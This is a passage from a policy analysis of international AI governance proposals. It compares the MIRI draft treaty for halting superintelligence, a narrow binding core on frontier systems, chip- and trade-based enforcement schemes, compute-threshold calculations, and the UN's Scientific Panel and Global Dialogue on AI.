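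Other parties could ask for an inspection of a suspected site, send a representative to the division that classifies research, propose amendments, which the Council would not have to adopt, and attend a review conference every three years, but they would not have a vote. An amendment would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed on it, so Kenya could be bound by new obligations that its parliament had never seen. Kenya would have consented to this procedure by joining. On the reasoning of the *Wimbledon* case, such consent is a use of sovereignty, so the legal basis is fairly sound, but the loss of policy autonomy would be large.

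In return, members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and keep their larger clusters running. Access to chip-making equipment would require the Council's consensus. Council members alone would pay the coalition's regular budget, which would help poorer states, though each state would still pay for its own enforcement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also suggests access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical assistance and cost-sharing for lower-income countries. But no article obliges anyone to provide these, and a negotiator for a non-frontier state would want them in the text.

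Under the draft's dispute procedure, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't resolve the complaint, the matter goes to the Council, which can demand more monitoring, order the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. This might work well between Kenya and Peru, but it would work badly for a complaint against the United States or China, because the Council needs consensus and the draft has no rule that excludes an accused member from the decision. Either country could also block an inspection on its own territory. No article sends disputes to an independent court.

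An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave the other parties much more power. It appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others |
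| Council decisions | Usually by majority | By consensus |
| Assembly of all parties | One vote each; sets policy and budget and elects council members | None, apart from a review conference every three years |
| Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | An international agency decides; no reply in 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Amendments | Any party can block them | The Council decides |
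| Regular budget | All parties contribute | Council members contribute |

The main training limits, the 16-chip rule, and the provisions on the use of force are almost the same in both drafts, so someone who accepts the whole argument about common danger could still prefer the earlier draft's form of government.

### Does common danger justify rule by two states?

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council partly by arguing that a treaty on a fast-moving technology is easier to adjust quickly if few states have to agree. This is not very convincing, because the earlier draft also allowed quick changes with a fifteen-member council. The head of the agency could change the limits immediately in an emergency, and the council had 24 hours to reach consensus before voting.

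Scher and colleagues' better reply is that the United States and China would probably refuse any other arrangement. No halt is possible without them, and under the earlier draft the other thirteen council members could outvote the two countries on matters that both consider vital to their own security. A non-frontier state that accepts the premise about extinction should prefer an unequal halt to none, and it has no say in American and Chinese training runs today either. The halt would also constrain those two countries more than any others, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. If someone did build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, Scher and colleagues think between one and ten people might control it.

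This is a good argument for giving the United States and China a veto, but a much weaker one for denying every other state a vote. Negotiators could create an elected council in which the two frontier states each had a veto, as they do in the UN Security Council, but neither draft includes this option.

Another problem is who could end the halt. The Council can raise the training ceiling by consensus, which at first means the United States and China could agree between themselves to start building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as a defence against pressure to relax the limits. The rule would stop either country from relaxing them alone, but it would not protect anyone else if both changed their minds. If the treaty is justified because everyone's life is at stake, other states have at least as strong a claim to a say in lifting the limits as in imposing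 them.

The economic effects would be unequal too. American and Chinese companies could continue to sell models trained above the ceiling, while nobody else could train a rival. Models with published weights would reduce this advantage, since anyone who had downloaded one could keep running it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry, but consider these losses justified. A government that thinks the danger is remote will see a treaty that protects the position of today's leading AI suppliers.

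### How the draft treats states that stay outside

The treaty could not legally bind a state that had not joined, so the draft makes it very hard for such a state to do what the treaty forbids. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need authorisation to sell it ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in modern phones and laptops, so staying outside would put much more than the state's AI industry at risk.

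The MIRI Technical Governance Team would also ban imports of AI services from non-parties and restrict raw materials for non-parties' AI supply chains. Researchers who moved abroad to continue prohibited work would risk arrest, and states that resisted could face sanctions and visa bans. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join willingly once they understand the risk, but also count on US and Chinese influence to bring in reluctant ones. For reluctant states, joining would look more like coercion, in Krasner's sense, than like a contract, though their consent would still almost certainly be valid.

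Article XII allows any party to take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or company, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies it must follow milder measures such as sanctions. The acting state must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

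These safeguards look weaker given Article II, which presumes that any unauthorised development above the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose a company in a non-party state uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model for that country's health service. Dozens of models in ordinary use were trained with more. Another country could still treat the run as evidence of a project that threatened humanity, and act on its own judgement. The Council would review the action, but it probably couldn't rule against one of its own members without that member's agreement.

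Scher and colleagues base the right to strike first on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. Self-defence is much harder to extend to a training run, because the developer may intend no harm and nobody can say whether the run would cause any. The parties can promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but they cannot waive a non-party's rights. Under Article 103, obligations under the Charter also prevail over those under any other treaty.

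A lawful alternative is for the Security Council to authorise force, which it can do against a threat to peace. Under the draft, states would normally appeal to the Council before using force, but they would not need its approval. Requiring approval would give military action a much stronger legal basis. However, Britain, France or Russia could then veto an urgent strike, which supporters of the halt would probably find unacceptable.

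Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write down the limits in advance. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out together, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states take such action, but not that it is legal or works reliably. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues point out, and by their own standard even one such failure with superintelligence would be unacceptable.

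The reason to expect better results with AI is that so few companies can make advanced chips. Production depends on ASML and TSMC, and three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for an outsider to produce state-of-the-art chips. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. The team therefore thinks the halt could work without every state joining, although it admits that research by outsiders could slowly reduce the coalition's advantage.

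This reply changes the original argument, because the limits would still have to apply everywhere but would need agreement only from the states that make chips or own large numbers of them. South Korea and the Netherlands could ask for a lot in return for joining. A small country with few chips would have almost nothing to bargain with, since its decision would make little difference, but other states would also have less reason to threaten it.

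Taiwan is an awkward case because it is indispensable to chip production and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections. It already does something similar for its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Leaving the agreement and relaxing the limits

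A state gives up less autonomy by joining an agreement it can leave. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must remove all its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it would still be subject to protective actions as a non-party. This right to leave would be close to worthless for a country whose hospitals and banks run AI on domestic data centres.

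Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives exit a larger role. Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO members and China, with a few weaker AI developers outside it. He or she distinguishes withdrawal by one state from a relaxation condition, a test that must be met before the parties raise the computing limit. A good condition should accurately track whether AI development has become safe, be easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty and have some precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, partly because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.

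These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and gives every state a regular chance to reconsider, but the risk may be just as high on the day the limits expire. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the final year preparing to race, and interested parties would know when to lobby. A test based on progress in safety research would be more accurate, but governments and experts might disagree for years about whether anyone had passed it. A right to withdraw after extraordinary events protects sovereignty best, but Finke rates it low on both accuracy and verifiability. These ratings are one researcher's judgements.

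Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, subject to the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. Any party could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the members would have time to leave and resume their own development before the outsider overtook them.

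This would give a non-frontier party much more freedom than the MIRI draft does, but it would make the agreement less reliable. A member could leave and keep its chips, and the others would have four months to respond. The short term is also hard to reconcile with a halt that may need to last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

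A withdrawal clause may be more useful to strong states than to weak ones. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal if extraordinary events jeopardised a party's supreme interests. North Korea used a nearly identical clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal. For most states without frontier AI, a vote on when to relax the limits would probably be more useful than a right to withdraw. Finke's main plan is for all the parties to accept the conditions for relaxing the limits, but under its fallback a chosen group of signatories could decide for everyone.

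## The case for binding rules on frontier systems only

Most AI policy needs no international agreement. Malawi can decide whether its courts may use chatbots, and Japan can decide how copyright applies to training data, without endangering anyone in Brazil. Supporters of a narrow agreement accept that a few very capable systems could do harm in every country at once. They would write binding rules for those systems and leave each government to decide the rest.

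*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, partly supports this division. It compares nine policy areas by whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could escape a rule by moving, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national rules need to be compatible. It finds strong benefits from international rules on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and the oversight of companies that rent out computing power, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and bias. Two of its findings fit the division less well. It finds strong benefits for content provenance (ways to show where a text or image came from), although governments usually treat content as a domestic matter. It also places chip distribution in the group with lower or mixed benefits, although the toughest plans for enforcing a narrow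 agreement rely on controlling chips.

### A binding core and two looser layers

In his July 2026 paper for ICT4Peace, Stauffacher takes banking as his model. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system, and kept their own rules for the others. Regulators identify these banks by their size and by judging how complex they are, how many ties they have to other banks and how easily another bank could replace them.

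The binding core for AI would cover loss of human control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Like the earlier rules, it would use both a number and a judgement to decide what is covered. A system would come under it only if its training passed a threshold somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and it had demonstrated capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". That threshold is ten to a hundred times the EU's, so most general-purpose models would fall outside. The same rules would apply to American, Chinese, European and open models, and Stauffacher thinks this neutrality makes them negotiable between rivals.

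Stauffacher would add voluntary technical cooperation to the core of binding rules. Governments would share methods for testing models, use common formats for incident reports and documentation, and recognise one another's assessments, so that a model assessed in South Korea would not need the same assessment again in Canada. The national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the UN's telecommunication agency already do some of this work. He expects states and developers to join because incompatible rules cost them money.

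Each state still decides everything else: how companies deploy AI, what content it may produce, where data must stay, what the government buys and which industries it supports. A parliament could still block a model until its own regulator had tested it. Stauffacher compares the resulting variety to federalism, in which governments can learn from one another's experiments.

A high threshold also makes checking compliance much less intrusive. At realistic speeds, a developer would need roughly 29,000 H100 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so inspectors could concentrate on the few countries with data centres of that size. Under the MIRI draft's 16-chip rule, they would have to watch small clusters in nearly every country. A developer could spread a run over several sites or take longer, so the difference in practice would be smaller than these numbers suggest, but still large.

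Stauffacher is much clearer about which systems the core covers than about what it requires, and he lists no duties for developers, such as tests or licences. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would fill part of this gap. Auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, along with their developers' information security and governance, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. "Military harm" also needs a definition, because a broad reading could bring national defence policy into the core, which neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept.

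### Why Stauffacher ties obligations to access

Stauffacher argues that getting advanced AI is a more pressing problem for most governments than governing it. They will not accept a treaty if it looks as though the countries that already have the technology are trying to keep others from getting it. He therefore wants states to negotiate safety duties and access together, in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired limits on nuclear weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Many in the Global South think the nuclear states kept that promise poorly, so Stauffacher insists that access to AI be funded and arrive early.

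Access in this sense usually means help with adapting open models to local languages, laws, farming and health care, rather than training a frontier model. He thinks this adaptation delivers most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. Access also means regional computing centres for countries that could not afford their own, and open models that development banks pay to build and maintain. Donors would have to finance electricity, internet connections and training as well as chips, because the chips are useless without power and engineers to run them, and about a third of the world's people are still offline.

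This is a convincing account of what most states want, but it doesn't explain why the frontier states would provide it. If the core covers only systems above 10^26 FLOP, the United States and China could regulate nearly all of them in a treaty between themselves. Stauffacher's claim that no binding regime will appear without a credible offer of access therefore looks too strong. The narrower the core, the less other states give up by joining, and the less they can ask for in return. A Gulf state that hosts very large data centres could bargain over inspections, but Malawi would rely on donors' goodwill unless poorer states refused as a group and the frontier states cared about having their support.

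### Two ways to enforce the rules through trade

Stauffacher does not say what would happen to a state that ignored the core. Two older proposals answer that question with trade restrictions.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would assess each state's laws and its ability to enforce them, while national regulators would oversee individual companies. Member states would refuse to import products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified state. They could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to such a state. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the UN's aviation agency, and it can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator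 falls short.

In the strongest version of this plan, a state must write the trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. If the bans were already law, politicians would instead have to act to stop the punishment. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch and that the exit of one or two large markets could lead others to leave in turn. To support the use of trade measures in general, they cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

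In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) relies on chips alone. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set safeguards for frontier training and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, member states would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state not found compliant. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part. A state that lost its supply would keep the chips it had, but Belfield expects each generation to be outdated within years or even months.

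The Secure Chips Agreement would restrict far fewer goods than certification would. Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, whereas an import ban on anything with uncertified AI in its supply chain could eventually cover most products that contain software. But certification would be less intrusive in how it is enforced, because national regulators would deal with the companies. Belfield's agency would monitor projects and facilities, and might one day inspect data centres itself, though he describes the difference between the two plans as a matter of degree.

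Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is the more likely outcome. Such an agency would leave out one of the two frontier states while binding many countries that build no frontier AI. It might keep chips from careless newcomers, but it couldn't put the same limits on rivals, which is the purpose Stauffacher gives the core.

### How a state with no frontier models would have to change its law

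Both trade plans apply the condition to the state, so a high threshold for models does not exempt a country that trains nothing near it. Suppose Peru wants 2,000 advanced chips for a data centre shared by its hospitals and universities.

Peru would need a licensing law before it could be certified. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for companies that train models above some level of computation, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Perhaps no Peruvian developer would need a model licence, but Peru would still have to pass the law, because the organisation certifies the legal system. The new data centre would need a licence at once. Its operator would have to account for every chip, turn away unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes.

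Peru would then have to show that it could enforce the law. It could ask the International AI Organization to monitor companies on its behalf, which would be cheaper than building a technical agency, but Peru would still have to impose the penalties itself. If certification also required the trade bans, Peru would have to stop importing products that used AI from uncertified states. If China remained outside, a rural clinic might lose an inexpensive diagnostic tool built on a Chinese open model. Such decisions are part of procurement and industrial policy, which Stauffacher promises to leave to national governments.

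The Secure Chips Agreement would require less of Peru. Peru would adopt the agency's safeguards for frontier training, though nobody in Peru does such training, and would track its chips through a registry and occasional audits. Belfield also discusses chips that report their location, or that slow down or stop without regular outside approval. Peru could keep buying Chinese software. If it stopped complying, chip deliveries would stop until it fixed the problem.

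Peru could lawfully refuse either arrangement and go without the chips. Belfield concedes that critics may see an unfair division between states allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it, and he expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent any limit. He answered in 2024 that American export controls already decided who could buy chips, and that his agreement would at least offer a way to qualify. This is a good answer for a state that cannot get chips now, but the agreement adds a condition for a state that can buy them freely. Even so, Peru would probably have more control over its own plans under a published standard and an agency's finding than under a foreign official's decision on each licence.

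### One university training run under three sets of rules

The proposals differ most in what they would ask of an ordinary research project. Imagine that a university runs 512 H100 chips for 30 days. At the price that Scher and colleagues give for 2025, the chips would cost about $16 million. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, some 40 per cent of its rated maximum. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so the total is:

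512 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.592 × 10^6) ≈ 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The calculation assumes that the chips run without interruption, use 16-bit arithmetic and train one general-purpose language model from scratch. It leaves out failed runs and small experiments. For the MIRI draft and Stauffacher's core, it also assumes that the university's country is a party.

| Rules | Threshold in FLOP | Size of the run against it | What the university would have to do |
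|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 for approval; 10^24 for a ban | 53 times the first; about half the second | Hand over code and data for review, use only approved techniques, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and keep the chips in a declared facility |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for a presumption of systemic risk | About one nineteenth | Meet the basic duties for general-purpose models if it puts the model on the EU market |
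| Stauffacher | 10^26 to 10^27, plus demonstrated capability | Between 1/190 and 1/1,900 | Nothing under the binding core; national law applies |

The run would pass the MIRI draft's approval threshold after about 14 hours. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. The cluster is 32 times the largest size the draft allows without monitoring, so the country would also have to register the chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them.

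In the EU, the university would have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated its model individually. The model would probably still count as general-purpose, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10^23 FLOP as the usual threshold for models that generate language. The basic duties for general-purpose models, which include technical documentation and a copyright policy, would not apply while the university used the model only for research, because the definition that accompanies *Article 51* of the Act excludes research models not yet placed on the market.

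At the same speed, the cluster would need more than fifteen years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Stauffacher's core would therefore impose no obligations on the university, although the university could choose to use the shared formats for testing and documentation. The trade plans might still affect it. The run falls below the licence levels Trager and colleagues suggest, but under Belfield's agreement the university might be unable to buy 512 chips if its country had failed the agency's review.

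The result changes if the university adapts an existing model. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the university used all of its 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train that model further, the run would be about five times the MIRI draft's ceiling for work on older models. The draft would prohibit it unless the technical body made an exception. EU rules would probably not treat the university as the provider of a new model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original model's training computation, and the university would use about 18 per cent. Stauffacher would want development money to support the project. The two approaches do differ, although the MIRI ban would catch fewer adaptations than this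 example suggests, because most use far less computation.

### Whether the core would stay narrow

The university's freedom under Stauffacher's core depends on a compute threshold, but developers will be able to do more with the same compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms went on improving threefold each year, a developer with the university's 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP could, in a little under five years, match a model that today takes 10^26 FLOP, about 190 times as much. That rate, which Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 estimate, is an average, and a single advance can save more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a sevenfold saving by itself.

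Meanwhile, the largest runs keep growing. Belfield reports a projection that developers could carry out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which is 2,000 times the lower end of Stauffacher's range. Negotiators would therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to mark a dangerous level of ability must fall by a factor of three each year, which would take it from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, the level of the MIRI draft's ban, in just over four years. It must rise instead if it is meant to single out the few largest developers. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they affect only a few systems. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review call for regular revision because training is getting cheaper, which is a reason to lower thresholds. Stauffacher wants the core to cover only the very top of the frontier and also to control extreme risks, but after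 a few years a single threshold may not be able to do both.

The best argument for a rising threshold is that societies adapt. Once a dangerous ability has existed for a while, governments may have better vaccines and companies may have repaired their software, so the threshold can rise to cover only newer systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. If they are right about even one such technology, a narrow agreement must either widen to cover more systems or stop controlling that danger.

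Open models make the choice harder. In their 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and describe both as near the frontier of the time. Both used at most a twentieth of the computation at the lower end of Stauffacher's range, so the core would not have covered them. Anyone could download them, and no treaty could recall the copies. Stauffacher warns that capable models are moving onto small devices and out of the large data centres that regulators can watch. Yet he also relies on open models to give poorer states access, which is compatible with limiting binding rules to frontier systems only while the open models remain safe enough to share.

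His capability test would not solve this, because a system must meet it in addition to the compute threshold, so a dangerous model trained with little compute would escape the rules. A second developer that only matched last year's most dangerous model would also not be "well beyond the prior state of the art", so the core might bind the first developer but not the second. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would work better. Letting either test suffice would also cover dangerous models trained with little compute, but it would give the people who run the tests power over models of any size.

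Those tests are not yet good enough to rely on that heavily. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI safety institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably not much help to an attacker, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The tests also come too late for anyone who fears losing control of a system during training. This is the main reason to keep a compute threshold despite its faults.

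Developers can also exploit the wording of a threshold. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit. The two sides did not agree on a better definition until 1979. An AI company might stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under a threshold of 10^26, or use less computation in training and more when people use the model. Specialists still disagree about whether a threshold should count computation used after training.

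### Who revises the threshold

If the training compute threshold has to change, the body that changes it decides which countries have developers subject to the binding rules. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^24 operations would bring in universities and small companies in dozens of states whose parliaments had ratified a treaty covering a few very large developers.

The EU shows how much discretion a regulator can have over which models the rules cover. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold or add others. It can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its number of users and its access to tools. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a change in the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the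 threshold. A worldwide treaty would need its own safeguards, since it would have no parliament and perhaps no court.

Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel on AI conduct the review on a fixed timetable, and he asks governments to resist extending the core beyond the extreme risks. He does not say whether the panel's number would bind states automatically. If it did, scientists would be setting legal duties for whole countries. If states had to approve each change, revisions might come too late. In the work that Scholefield and colleagues review, Heim and Koessler want revisions as often as every couple of months, while Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty has its parties meet at least once a year. A worldwide conference could hardly meet much more often than that.

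*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends reviewing rules frequently and stating their purpose clearly in the text. A treaty whose stated purpose was to prevent biological attacks and loss of control would give a government grounds to object if others tried to use the threshold against, for example, political disinformation. The objection would help only if an independent body could rule on it.

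The make-up of the governing body also matters. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and giving others to non-frontier states, technical experts and civil society. The MIRI draft has a useful emergency rule that lets its technical head change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Negotiators could also set different voting rules for raising and lowering a threshold. Frontier states would care most about being able to veto a threshold too strict for their companies. A non-frontier state would have more reason to ask that any lasting reduction win a majority of the states whose developers it would newly cover.

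## The case for a UN process among equal states

In most of the plans described so far, a few states write the rules and the rest decide whether to accept them. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China control of its governing council, and Belfield's chip agreement needs only five participants. Advocates of a UN process object that a state whose hospitals run on foreign models can seldom risk refusing a finished agreement, so its best chance to protect its policy autonomy comes earlier, while negotiators can still change the text. They think no body smaller than the UN, with its 193 members, can give every state that chance.

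### The argument for universal membership

Camelli and de Mooij (2026) make this case in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper for New York University's Center on International Cooperation. They concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that rules from such groups will reflect the balance of power among the few states and companies that have the technology. They cite figures from the UN's telecommunication agency showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such centre. They believe only the UN can take up sovereignty, fairness and safety in one forum. Norway paid for the paper and later helped to launch one of the declarations discussed below, so the paper comes from within the campaign for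 a UN process.

A seat in the negotiations does not by itself protect a state from having rules imposed on it. If the General Assembly could adopt binding AI rules by simple majority, 97 states could impose them on the other 96, which would have much the same complaint as a state outside a club of rule-making states. To prevent this, each state must be able to refuse the rules, either because adoption requires consensus or because the state can stay out without unbearable consequences. The law of treaties already lets every state stay out, but it does not limit the consequences. Beyond that right, a UN process mainly gives each state a say in the wording. That say is strongest under consensus, which also gives the United States and China a veto.

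States with equal seats can still have unequal influence. Camelli and de Mooij warn that small states may end up negotiating with companies as well as governments, because technical knowledge brings political influence. A delegation that cannot judge a claim about model testing will probably defer to one that can.

### What the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue may do

The UN now has a scientific body and a discussion forum for AI. The General Assembly set their mandate in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* of the two bodies (2025), which member states adopted by consensus on 26 August.

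The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may have the same nationality or the same employer. US and Chinese nationals can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats between them. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

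The Panel summarises existing research in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can tell governments that current safety tests miss certain dangers, but not that they should license training runs above 10^26 operations. Stauffacher's plan to have the Panel review a compute threshold would probably need a new mandate.

The Panel has issued strong warnings despite this limit. IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, summarises the Panel's first report as a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In September the Panel called for new safeguards because the current ones were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Governments can cite these findings whether they want strict rules or prefer a different remedy.

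The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss safety, human rights, open models, gaps in capacity and the compatibility of national rules. Two co-chairs write their own summary, which is not a text the governments have agreed. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format and point out that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. It depends on existing staff and voluntary contributions, which may also pay for travel by delegates from developing countries.

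Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. In the UN General Assembly's June 2025 draft, the phrase "non-military domain" only described an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. By the July draft, negotiators had turned it into a limit on the two bodies themselves, and the final resolution keeps that limit. The UN process therefore leaves out military harm, one of the dangers Stauffacher puts in his binding core.

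The resolution provides for one negotiation, in which the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when member states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

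### What the first Dialogue produced

Hopes were high for the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Tammsaar wanted it to "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunication agency. Fifty states completed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, interprets the choice of two small countries as an attempt to move such forums away from the Western states that usually dominate them.

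More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, attended the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports delegations from 163 countries, so at least 30 of the 193 UN members sent none, though all could attend. Brookings described the forum as including all 193.

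The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw governments converging. First, AI can help development if countries build the capacity to use it as well as gaining access to it. Second, gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop or govern AI. Third, governments should consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular. Fourth, the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" because nobody can govern AI alone.

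Hardly any government would object to these points, which oblige no one to act. Camelli and de Mooij had proposed going much further, with a framework agreement whose six annexes would include a common system for testing frontier models and a scheme for access to computing power. They expected the work to take at least two Dialogues, so the lack of an agreement in July is not yet a failure. Still, the plan does not fit the institution very well, because a forum that does not negotiate would have to produce an agreement with help from a Panel that may only summarise research.

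The meeting offered some reassurance to governments that fear uniform rules. A speaker from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, told delegates that national systems can work together without a single governance model, according to the United Nations transcript. Kenya, for example, could keep stricter duties for AI providers than Japan while both used the same format for incident reports.

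### What developing countries ask for

Developing countries speak less about limits on frontier models than about money, computing power and a share in decisions. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, called on governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress, in its statement to the Geneva meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, used stronger language at its 2023 Havana summit, rejecting technological monopolies that hold back its members' development, although that declaration concerned technology in general.

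The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy similarly sets out an African approach centred on development, and it lists regional and international cooperation as one of five areas of work, alongside capacity, investment, the benefits of AI and its risks. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research centre rather than an African government, goes further in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*. It calls for African countries to design governance models that suit their own economies, for a global fund for computing power in poorer regions, and for firm prohibitions based on human rights, ideally in a worldwide convention.

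The submission usefully shows that poorer countries need not choose between national freedom and binding rules. A government may want to set its own rules for AI in schools and also want a treaty that bans certain uses everywhere. Its view of binding rules will depend on the subject and on whether it helped write the treaty.

### China's initiative and its new organisation

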